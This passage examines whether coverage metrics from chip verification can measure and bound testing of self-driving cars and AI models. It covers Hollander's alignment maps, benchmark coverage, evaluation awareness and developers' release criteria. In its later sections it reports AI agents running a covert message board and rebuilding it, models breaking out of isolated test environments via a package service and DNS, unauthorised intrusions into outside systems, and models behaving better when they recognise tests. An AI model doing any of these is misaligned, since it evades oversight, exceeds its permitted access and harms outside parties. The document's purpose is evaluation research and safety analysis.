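Even if coverage measures only activation, higher coverage might still correlate with finding more bugs. Software researchers studied this first. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes created 31,000 test suites from the existing tests of five large Java programs and measured each suite's coverage and the share of planted faults it detected. Larger suites did better on both measures, but among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate. Raising coverage by adding tests may therefore help mainly because there are more tests.

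Later work on fuzzing is mixed on whether higher coverage goes with finding more bugs. A fuzzer generates large numbers of random inputs, often by altering earlier ones. Many fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they keep the inputs that reach new code. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues saw no fundamental reason why maximising coverage should find bugs, but thought the success of coverage-guided fuzzers implied a correlation. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier research that found a strong correlation.

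For chips, most of the evidence comes from fuzzers that run random programs on open-source processors. *SoK* (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this field and concluded that higher coverage does not necessarily go with better bug detection. The review included no experiments, and the published results it drew on are hard to compare. Some papers report coverage gains of 0.3% to 2.2%, with totals below 70%, and many don't say what kinds of coverage make up the total. Results for the same tool can also differ widely. The developers of the fuzzer TheHuzz needed 1.81 million tests to find one bug in a processor. Other researchers had to rebuild TheHuzz because it wasn't public, and their versions found the same bug in 93 and 1,480 tests.

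Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct experiment in *Encarsia*. They studied 177 real bugs in open-source processors and found that all of them came from mixed-up signals or faulty conditions. They then planted bugs of both kinds in three processors and used formal tools to prove that each one could affect a program's results. According to the project's page on *Encarsia*, two coverage-guided fuzzers each found 41.67% of the bugs, and they found the same ones with coverage guidance switched off. A third fuzzer, *Cascade* (Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi, 2024), doesn't use coverage. It found 40% and was much faster.

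This is good evidence against those coverage metrics, which automatically count changes in certain registers. The researchers suspect that almost any input raises such a count, because so much of a processor is active at once. The result is weaker evidence against functional coverage, where an engineer chooses the situations to cover. The experiment also tested coverage as a way to choose the next input, not as a rule for when to stop.

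Coverage seems more promising when the metric matches the type of bug. In *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts*, Geier, Hajipour and Reineke (2025) looked for security leaks in which a program's running time reveals secret data. They ran two copies of a processor on the same program with different secrets, and measured coverage by where the copies' internal states diverged. They repeated the search 100 times with each method on BOOM, a processor known to leak.

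| How the fuzzer chose programs to alter | Median tests to the first leak |
|---|---|
| Favoured programs with rare coverage | 279 |
| Kept any program with new coverage | 326 |
| Ignored coverage, kept up to 1,000 programs | 338.5 |
| Ignored coverage, kept up to 100 programs | 1,077.5 |

Geier and colleagues conclude that more coverage leads to faster discovery, but the difference between 279 and 338.5 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.187). Only the last method did significantly worse than the best, and it also had a much smaller store of programs, so lower coverage may not explain its result. The comparison may understate the benefit of guidance, because the methods behaved identically until the store was a tenth full, and some runs found a leak before then.

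*SimFuzz* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from 42 programs that had exposed bugs. Its fuzzer altered these programs without coverage guidance and found 17 bugs, 14 of them new. This doesn't show that guidance is useless, because the paper compares its fuzzer with a coverage-guided rival only on coverage, not on bugs found. Starting from the historical programs, the fuzzer reached 73.2% coverage against the rival's 71.3%. With two other sets of starting programs, it scored about six percentage points lower.

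Twelve of the 17 bugs were in NEMU, the software model that engineers use to check a processor called XiangShan. One involved an instruction that takes the number of an encryption round, which the specification limits to between 0 and 10. Both XiangShan and NEMU wrongly accepted larger numbers, so a test that ran the instruction with an illegal number and compared the two results would have found no difference.

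## Applying coverage maps to self-driving cars and AI models

Coverage-driven verification can be applied to systems other than chips, as long as a team has a way to generate varied situations, a list of the ones that matter, and checkers. Yoav Hollander, who developed the e language for chip testbenches in the 1990s, later founded Foretellix to bring the method to self-driving vehicles. In 2026 he proposed using it to train and test AI models.

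### Scenarios in place of input sequences

Measuring a self-driving car's testing by distance has the same weakness as measuring a chip's testing by simulated clock cycles. A car can drive a very long way on dry motorways without meeting a difficult situation. Foretellix (2018) therefore promoted shifting focus from "quantity of miles" to "quality of coverage".

A vehicle test begins with a scenario, such as another car cutting in ahead. The engineer leaves some details open, such as the other car's speed and how close it comes, and a program draws them at random within limits. A simulator runs the scenario with the driving software in control. Checkers examine how the software drove, and a coverage collector records the conditions it met. *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) lists the dimensions along which scenarios vary.

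| Dimension | Examples |
|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Cutting in, following another vehicle, crossing a junction |
| Other road users | How assertive and law-abiding they are, how dense the traffic is |
| Road | Motorway or street, width, curvature |
| Weather | Clear, rain, snow, blizzard |
| Country | Side of the road, local rules |
| Faults | Puncture, camera failure, lost communication |
| Passenger requests | Emergency stop, change of route |

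If each of these seven dimensions had ten values, there would be ten million combinations. Crossing only two dimensions at a time would take 2,100 bins, because there are 21 pairs of dimensions and each pair has 100 combinations. Every run would count towards 21 of those bins, one for each pair. Engineers can add larger crosses where they suspect that conditions interact. In its 2016 essay, Foretellix called coverage "a reflection of our fears" and gave the example of dense traffic during a snowstorm.

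Developers of self-driving systems increasingly train one large neural network to do the whole job, so engineers can't check the messages between its parts as they would check a bus between two blocks of a chip. The map also helps make up for this by dividing the system's behaviour into areas from the outside.

Checking a self-driving car is harder than checking the FIFO, where every read had one right answer. A rule against driving on the pavement has exceptions, and the car will have some near-collisions because other drivers make mistakes. Engineers therefore track many problems as rates. In Hollander's example, near-collisions per kilometre in typical San Francisco traffic are 30% higher one week. Such a comparison needs plenty of data, because a rise from 10 near-collisions to 13 could easily be chance, while a rise from 200 to 260 over the same distance is unlikely to be.

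Engineers keep adding to the map. If a bug exposes an area they hadn't considered, they write a new scenario for it. If many bugs turn up at junctions, they give junctions more weight, and if the company plans to expand to Japan, they add driving on the left. New bins start empty, so the coverage percentage falls. If a team has hit 950 of 1,000 bins and then adds 200 more, its coverage drops from 95% to 79%, although its testing is no worse than before.

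Some surprises come from what Hollander calls "spec bugs", stated requirements that fail to capture what people want. In one real case, a stationary delivery robot blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had thought that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. Hollander recommends looking for such cases by mixing many dimensions at random. A self-driving Cruise car once hit a fire engine on the wrong side of the road that was running a red light. Few engineers would list that combination, but random mixing could produce it.

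Tests can cover every cell of a map and still miss failures. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) divided a robot's possible inputs into 5,075 cells. One strategy tested every cell but missed four of the known failure patterns, because inputs in the same cell could produce different behavior. The FIFO's bin for a read and write at full had the same problem.

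### Hollander's map for AI models

*Coverage-driven alignment* (Hollander, 2026) proposes a similar map for alignment, the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The proposal builds on research at Anthropic, where training the Claude model on examples of good behaviour barely helped, but training it on documents about its principles, together with fictional stories, cut misaligned behaviour by more than a factor of three. Hollander wants developers to use one map to decide both which stories to write and which situations to test.

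The post suggests starting with six dimensions: the type of temptation, the model's state of knowledge, complicating factors, the role the model plays, severity, and the principle at stake. Developers would cross two of them to form buckets (Hollander's word for bins) and choose values for the other four at random. Each bucket gets a failure rate and a coverage grade, which compares the number of tests run with the number expected. Hollander illustrates this with hypothetical figures for three buckets.

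| Model's role | Temptation | Failure rate | Share of expected tests run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | Reputation | 5.2% | 95% |
| AI assistant | Self-preservation | 1.1% | 100% |
| AI chief executive | Profit | 0.5% | 23% |

The chief executive bucket has the lowest failure rate but less than a quarter of its expected tests. If the plan called for 900 tests per bucket, the chief executive bucket would have one failure in 207 tests, and its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%. The assistant bucket would have ten failures in 900, which suggests a true rate between about 0.5% and 2%. Developers would need more chief executive tests to tell which of the two was safer. The researcher bucket has nearly all its expected tests and by far the most failures, so the model needs more training in that role.

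A chip team usually requires every test to pass before sign-off, so its coverage report doesn't have to include a failure rate. Hollander's developers would have to decide what failure rate they could accept in each bucket.

With a small map, drawing values for the other dimensions at random gives some protection against failures with more than two causes. Suppose each dimension has five values, and a failure in one bucket also requires a particular value of a third dimension. The chance that 20 tests in that bucket all miss it is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If the failure requires particular values of both a third and a fourth dimension, the chance rises to 0.96^20, or about 44%.

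Developers would write a few stories for each bucket, train the model, test it, and write more stories for the general area around each failure. They would then use reinforcement learning, which rewards success, to train the model on long tasks, and test every bucket again. Hollander's main example is an AI chief executive, because running a business well can involve withholding information and managing what people think, both of which are close to deception.

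Suppose an AI model colludes with a competitor on prices in one or two simulated runs. Developers would first vary the details of those runs to see how widespread the problem is. If the map already has a bucket for collusion, the model needs more training in that area. If nobody had thought of collusion, the developers have found a spec bug and need new buckets and checks as well as new stories.

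AI companies already find failures, retrain and retest. In *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (2026), Hollander says the new part is doing this against an explicit map, so that developers record what they have never tested as a remaining risk. The post applies the idea to two incidents at OpenAI. In one, AI agents ran a covert message board inside an internal software repository from early May. OpenAI wiped it in July without knowing it existed, and the agents rebuilt it within days. Hollander blames the delay in detecting the board on a missing checker and would add a dimension to the map for the ways agents can communicate.

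In the other incident, a model had instructions to post results only to Slack, but the text of its task included an instruction to post them to GitHub. The model posted them to GitHub. A map that crossed different sources of conflicting instructions would have had a bucket for this case.

### What the map can't do, and how readers replied

Hollander is the founder and chief technology officer of Foretellix, which sells coverage tools, so wider use of the method would benefit the company. The posts rely on an analogy with chips and vehicles, as Hollander acknowledges, and don't report a trial of the method on a model. Hollander also acknowledges the method's limits, including that verification is never complete and that engineers can't list spec bugs in advance.

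Long tasks are perhaps the hardest problem, according to Hollander. An AI chief executive might run vending machines or restaurants, and each kind of business has its own strategies and situations, so developers don't even have a fixed list of dimensions. Hollander suggests that they could make a separate map for each kind of business or organise one map by how harm comes about, but says both ideas need much more thought.

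Failure rates also lose their meaning against an adversary. If a bucket fails once in 10,000 random tests, ordinary users will seldom see the failure, but an attacker who finds the right input can use it every time. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, put this limit in mathematical form. They divided possible attacks on a model into cells, each with a severity from 0 to 1. Suppose developers repair a share ρ of the cells, leaving none of those above severity ε, and the worst unrepaired cell has severity U. If the repairs don't make other cells worse, then

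average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)U, and worst severity ≤ the larger of ε and U.

Repairing more cells lowers the limit on the average, but U stays the same until someone repairs the worst cell. Shihab and Afrin showed this with an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities.

| Cells covered and repaired | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
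| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

At 96%, the average severity is at most about 0.04, but the worst is still 0.62. Random use would give results near the average, while an attacker would look for the worst cell. Shihab and Afrin also keep separate counts of the cells a search has visited, the cells where it found a successful attack, and the cells developers have repaired. A report that gives only "coverage" could mean any of these three counts.

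Hollander accepts that the map works best for a model that is already mostly aligned. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter named David doubted that it would add much to Anthropic's approach, which relies on giving the model a good character. His reason was that chief executives don't become more ethical with experience. Hollander replied that the map would show where the character training had worked and where it had failed without anyone noticing. This is a good answer because a company that trusts its training still needs to test the result. Yuxin Zhang, who works on safety evaluation for vehicles and robots, supported the proposal and translated it into Chinese.

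A commenter on Hollander's July post, *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), made a more serious objection, arguing that once a deceptive model is capable enough, the only dimension that matters is whether someone is testing it, and a test can't easily cover the case where no one is. Hollander agreed that covering behaviour isn't enough against a fully formed adversary. But Hollander suggested that if deception develops gradually during training, developers might catch it in earlier versions of the model, using pairs of tests that differ only in their signs of oversight. This would fail, Hollander conceded, if deception appeared all at once or if the early versions could already recognise the tests.

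### Neuron coverage

An earlier attempt to bring coverage to AI copied code coverage directly. Counting lines of code says little about a neural network, because the same few lines do the arithmetic for every input. What the network has learned is in its numbers. *DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, therefore counted neurons, the network's small units of calculation:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output passed a threshold for at least one test ÷ all neurons.

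With ten randomly chosen inputs, Pei and colleagues reached 100% code coverage on every network they tried, while neuron coverage stayed below 34%. Neuron coverage was harder to achieve, but that didn't make it a good measure of how thoroughly a network had been tested.

Critics soon found that coverage could also be easy to achieve. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes an experiment in which 25 slightly altered images of handwritten digits achieved complete coverage. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), researchers retrained networks on sets of examples with increasing coverage, but the networks' quality did not rise steadily with coverage. Examples that raised coverage were also no better for retraining than examples that left it unchanged.

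*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested neuron coverage and several of its successors on language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5. It compared inputs designed to cause errors with inputs that merely contained noise. Both kinds are unfamiliar to the model, so a metric that detects errors should rise more for the first. The difference was only 0.32%. The metrics tracked variety better, following how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations and how evenly they represented different categories in 30 of 33.

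Guiding test generation with coverage produced slightly more error-causing inputs, 4.56% more according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction. Ren and colleagues call the metrics largely a placebo for finding errors. The models they tested are small by current standards, but the metrics are unlikely to work better on larger ones, because measuring every neuron takes more computation and a neuron's threshold still has no connection to any requirement. The processor fuzzers in the previous section had a similar weakness when they counted changes in registers.

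### What testers of language models count now

Some researchers now count features inside the model instead of neurons. *Less is Enough* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The researchers checked which features relevant to a task were missing from a set of examples, then generated new examples to supply them. This is a way to choose diverse training data, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model behaves correctly.

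Others count written requirements, which is closer to functional coverage. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) describes a way to find out which requirements in a prompt a set of tests checks. A language model first measures how unexpected a test is, given all the requirements. The method then draws the model's attention to one requirement, Rᵢ, and measures again. It counts Rᵢ as covered if

H(test | requirements, with Rᵢ emphasised) − H(test | requirements) < τ,

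where H is the measure of surprise and τ is a threshold of zero or less. In other words, emphasising the requirement must make the test more predictable. An engineer doesn't have to link each test to a requirement by hand, but the result depends on the language model's reading of both.

A third group maps behaviour. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) divides a language model's possible behaviours into a grid, runs an automated search for failures in each cell, and tracks the share of cells filled over 15,000 rounds for each model. Shihab and Afrin use the same search method on models that score steps of mathematical reasoning, with a grid of five kinds of misleading edit by five edit sizes. They warn that two edits in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning, and that the grid leaves out kinds of edit nobody thought of.

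### How much existing AI tests reach

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured the coverage of popular benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They took their map from the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, which lists 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should evaluate. They collected 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and had a language model sort them into these categories. They checked the sorting against a sample of 597 questions that people had labelled.

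On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or state false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The other 20 categories made up the remaining 7.2%. No question tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

These figures describe the six benchmarks well, but not all AI testing. Most of the six consist of exam-style questions, and MMLU alone supplies 115,700 of the total. A test of whether a model can copy itself would normally give it a computer and a task rather than a question. Still, the result shows that a large number of questions reveals little about coverage, much like the 50,000 hits that SiCortex's engineers found in a single bin.

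*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk each one tests.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, tested with predetermined questions or attacks | 170 |
| Expected risks, with a search for new examples | 33 |
| Problems documented in other research but seldom tested as safety risks | 5 |
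| Risks that nobody had anticipated | 2 |

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks, or 34%, state which risks they leave out. This low share matters more than the small number in the last row, because any developer can list known omissions, while a benchmark for unforeseen risks is very hard to write. The table counts benchmarks and doesn't measure how thoroughly each one covers its subject. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates coverage by subject for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. It rates coverage of unsafe tool use as high, but coverage of direct misuse as only moderate.

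Automated red-teaming programs, which search for ways to make a model misbehave, can generate new tests instead of relying on a fixed list. *X-AgentRed* (2026) reports that its tests used between 37.1% and 47.6% of an agent's available tools, depending on the agent. This was 2.5 to 3.4 times the share used by an earlier program called STAC. Its tests were also less repetitive, with the ten most common tools accounting for 24.3% of use, compared with 43.2% for STAC. Coverage was still growing when the budget ran out, so a longer run would probably have reached more tools. However, like code coverage, a count of tools doesn't record the circumstances in which the agent used each one.

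*AutoRedClaw* (2026) uses a map closer to Hollander's, in which each bucket pairs a risk category with an attack strategy. Coverage kept rising as the program generated more tests. Each successful attack cost no more than 10 cents on average, which makes it practical to revisit each bucket many times.

Automated red-teamers tend to settle on a few strategies that work, so a high success rate can hide a lack of variety. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluations report coverage of attack techniques alongside the success rate. It also cites evidence that, with the same number of training examples, models became more robust to unfamiliar attacks when the examples covered a wider range of skills.

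Shihab and Afrin's results are less encouraging for training guided by a map. They retrained one of their models on the attacks they had found, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. But they attribute the improvement to training on any attacks at all, not to the diversity of the attacks.

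## Can AI evaluation suites say when testing is finished?

A coverage map like Hollander's would show AI developers which situations they have tested. Chip teams also use their map to decide when to stop testing. This works, to the extent that it does, because a chip project has five things that an AI project may lack.

| What the stopping rule needs | Chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A specification from which to list cases | Yes, with gaps | Only for chosen risks |
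| A reliable judge of each result | Usually, if someone wrote the check | For some tasks |
| A test object that doesn't react to being tested | Yes | No longer a safe assumption |
| A way to prove that an unreached case is impossible | Often, for single blocks | Not for the model itself |
| A record of what the team left out | Yes, in exclusion files | Sometimes, and often confidential |

### Listing the cases and judging the results

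Engineers could list 20 situations for the FIFO because its specification defined what it stored and its pins limited what inputs could arrive. A chip team at least has a written description of what the chip should do, although specifications contain mistakes, as the 50 issues in the CV32E40P manual showed.

Because a language model accepts any text and its users keep finding new uses for it, developers start from the harms they most want to prevent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes this approach to misalignment. Its argument is a chain of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The seventh claim is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, so the whole argument depends on the company having thought of the important routes to a catastrophe. A chip team also assumes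 that its bins cover the important cases, but it can compare them with the specification, whereas Anthropic has to rely on its own judgement and that of its reviewers.

Some AI tasks have a clear test of success. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it either gets the data or doesn't. It is harder to check whether the model broke any rules on the way, because someone has to read a long transcript of its actions.

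Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

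The wider scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A scan with only a 47% chance of catching each such incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic could learn more by planting known violations among the transcripts, as chip teams plant faults in a design. If the scan caught all of 300 planted violations, its miss rate on cases like those would very probably be below 1%.

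### A model that may recognise the test

RTL has no means of detecting that it is being tested, but a language model reads its test, so it may notice that the situation is artificial and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

METR, a research organisation that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI models, warned in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that some of Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident, partly because of this problem. In March 2026, METR (2026) said that evaluation awareness might also weaken the results of alignment tests on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges, among the limitations in its August report, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

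A security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard evaluation results can be to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model, Claude Mythos 5, had internet access. In nine runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. The attack rate alone can't show whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising tests.

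A model can also be wrong about whether a situation is real. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A model that behaves badly because it believes it is in a simulation can therefore do real damage. Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence about real use if the model recognises the test.

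### Impossible cases and missing ones

Chip engineers can sometimes prove that no input will ever reach an empty bin. Developers have no comparable proof for a large language model. A model normally picks each word of its answer at random from a range of likely ones, so it may still give an answer that is very improbable. Jones, Tong and colleagues found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that many requests a model usually refuses will produce a harmful answer if someone repeats them often enough.

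Developers can restrict the model's surroundings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains models during research and what safeguards it adds when staff and then customers start to use them. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation.

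OpenAI's models twice got past such a barrier. In July, models in an internal security test reached the internet through a service that supplied software packages, and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI tightened its controls, but on 20 September an agent working on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks.

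A chip team would call "the model can't reach the internet" an exclusion, and a test had hit the excluded case. OpenAI's monitoring caught the error much as the Vortex team's gate catches faulty exclusions. Chip methods seem to fit this part of AI safety best. Engineers can list a network's services and rules and analyse which connections it allows, and a network doesn't behave differently because it is being tested.

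Commercial secrecy makes it harder to record what was left out, which should be the easiest of the five conditions to meet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

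A developer can't record a gap it hasn't noticed. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights the company's disclosure of a gap in one of its classifiers, which are filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap had lasted eleven months before anyone noticed it.

### What 10,000 clean trials show

If a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate is 0.0003, by the estimate used earlier for soak runs. A model that failed 3 times in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing every trial. At 100 million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.0003 would mean 30,000 failures daily. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the developer can't tell from this test. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 300 million trials without a failure.

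The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the judge detects every failure, and that the model behaves the same way in the test as outside it. The next table shows how much the bound grows when one of these assumptions is wrong.

| What is wrong with the 10,000 trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
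| The judge misses half of all failures | 6 in 10,000 | 60,000 |
| The model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| They are 100 prompts run 100 times each, and each prompt either always fails or never does | 3 in 100 | 3 million |
| They leave out a kind of request that makes up 1% of use | None for that 1% | Up to 1 million more |

More trials of the same kind would help with the first three rows but not the last two, where the developer needs different prompts and different kinds of request. If the model recognised every test, there would be no bound, however many trials it passed.

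Hitting a coverage bin once is also weaker evidence for a language model than for a chip design, because the model may pass a test once and fail it the next time. In RTL simulation, rerunning the same seed adds nothing, so one hit is enough to show how the design behaves in that exact run. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs. At that rate, a single run would have a 79% chance of showing no such actions, and ten runs would have about a 10% chance of showing none. Even with 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

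A developer who ran one clean trial in each bucket of a behaviour map could report 100% coverage and still know almost nothing about the failure rates, because the upper bound in each bucket would be 95%. With 100 buckets, 10,000 clean trials spread evenly would lower that bound to about 3%, and a million would lower it to about 0.03%. The map shows the developer which behaviours have had little testing, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to bound their failure rates.

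### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A chip test either hits a bin or doesn't, but with a language model, researchers can also estimate how close a request came to producing a bad answer. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these estimates to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

For each request, they estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers or, more cheaply, by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of one particular harmful answer. They then look at the requests with the highest probabilities, since those account for much of the risk. If p is a request's elicitation probability, they give it the score

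ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of records such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that the top scores should often follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance. Ten times as many requests shrank the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores lie on a straight line, each further tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size.

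| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance that the worst request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | About 1 in 15 |

A developer who had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no failure. But according to the forecast, once the model has many more users, someone will probably send a request with a real chance of causing one.

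Small probabilities also add up without any such request. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. Some misses were large, though, and the average error across all settings was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A simpler statistical method did worse, at about 250.

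For a release decision, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also warn that a forecast based on ten requests depends heavily on which requests were in the test.

The method's biggest restriction is that the test requests must come from the same source as the later ones. The experiment met this condition because one program wrote them all, but real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The results also cover only increases of up to a thousandfold, while going from 10,000 trials to 100 million daily uses is a ten-thousandfold increase. Within those limits, the method improves on counting failures because it can show that a clean test result is misleading, though it can't forecast a kind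 of behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

### What developers stop on

Developers have to release models without such guarantees, and their published policies describe what they use instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that recur across companies, including evaluating models at set times, drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, and halting development if dangerous capabilities appear before the company has suitable protections.

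These policies usually rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The same condition applies during development for a model that reaches Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

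In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating led OpenAI to require stronger safeguards. A threshold of this kind determines how much protection a model needs, but the company still has to judge whether it has tested enough to know which side of the threshold the model is on.

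OpenAI also requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to a new stage. 日本時事新聞 describes the evidence OpenAI gathers before each move:

| Move | Evidence |
|---|---|
| From isolated research to use by staff | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow the model's reasoning; replays of past coding sessions |
| From staff use to public release | Further alignment and safety tests; automated attacks on the most advanced models; outside testing of the most capable ones; a review of warnings that monitoring raised during staff use |

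日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short of the company's standard. The second move resembles a chip team's review of its bug-discovery curve because it uses findings from real work as well as from planned tests.

Time often limits outside testing. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and ran a small number of evaluations. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Ten days may be enough to notice a surprising jump in ability, but stopping because the time is up is the same kind of criterion as the calendar date on Motorola's sign-off list.

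A safety case, which is more ambitious, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already require one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

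Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) comes closer to a written criterion. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants developers to be able to make four claims with confidence before they continue:

- training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers
- strong evaluations and attacks by testers suggest that the model has no tendency to do so
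- the model never attempted it while the company's staff were using it
- the developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred

The last claim supports the other three as mutation analysis supports a coverage report, because both concern whether problems would be detected. If a developer can't detect subversive reasoning, a clean record of staff use means little. Apollo's list doesn't specify how strong the evaluations must be, and it covers only one kind of failure.

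Regulation has so far produced few numerical criteria for deciding when testing is finished. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit a California law and the European Union's code of practice, from which Prandi and colleagues took their map. The framework's scope depends on legal thresholds for computing power, which is easier to measure than risk but doesn't indicate how well anyone has tested a model. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards, and says that AISI doesn't want to impose requirements itself.

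None of these conditions specifies how much testing a developer must do, or what share of listed situations it must cover, before stopping. The conditions are also changing. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI has since proposed that developers share a series of safety checks. The proposal doesn't settle the exact threshold or how to pass the first check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary written with AI assistance.

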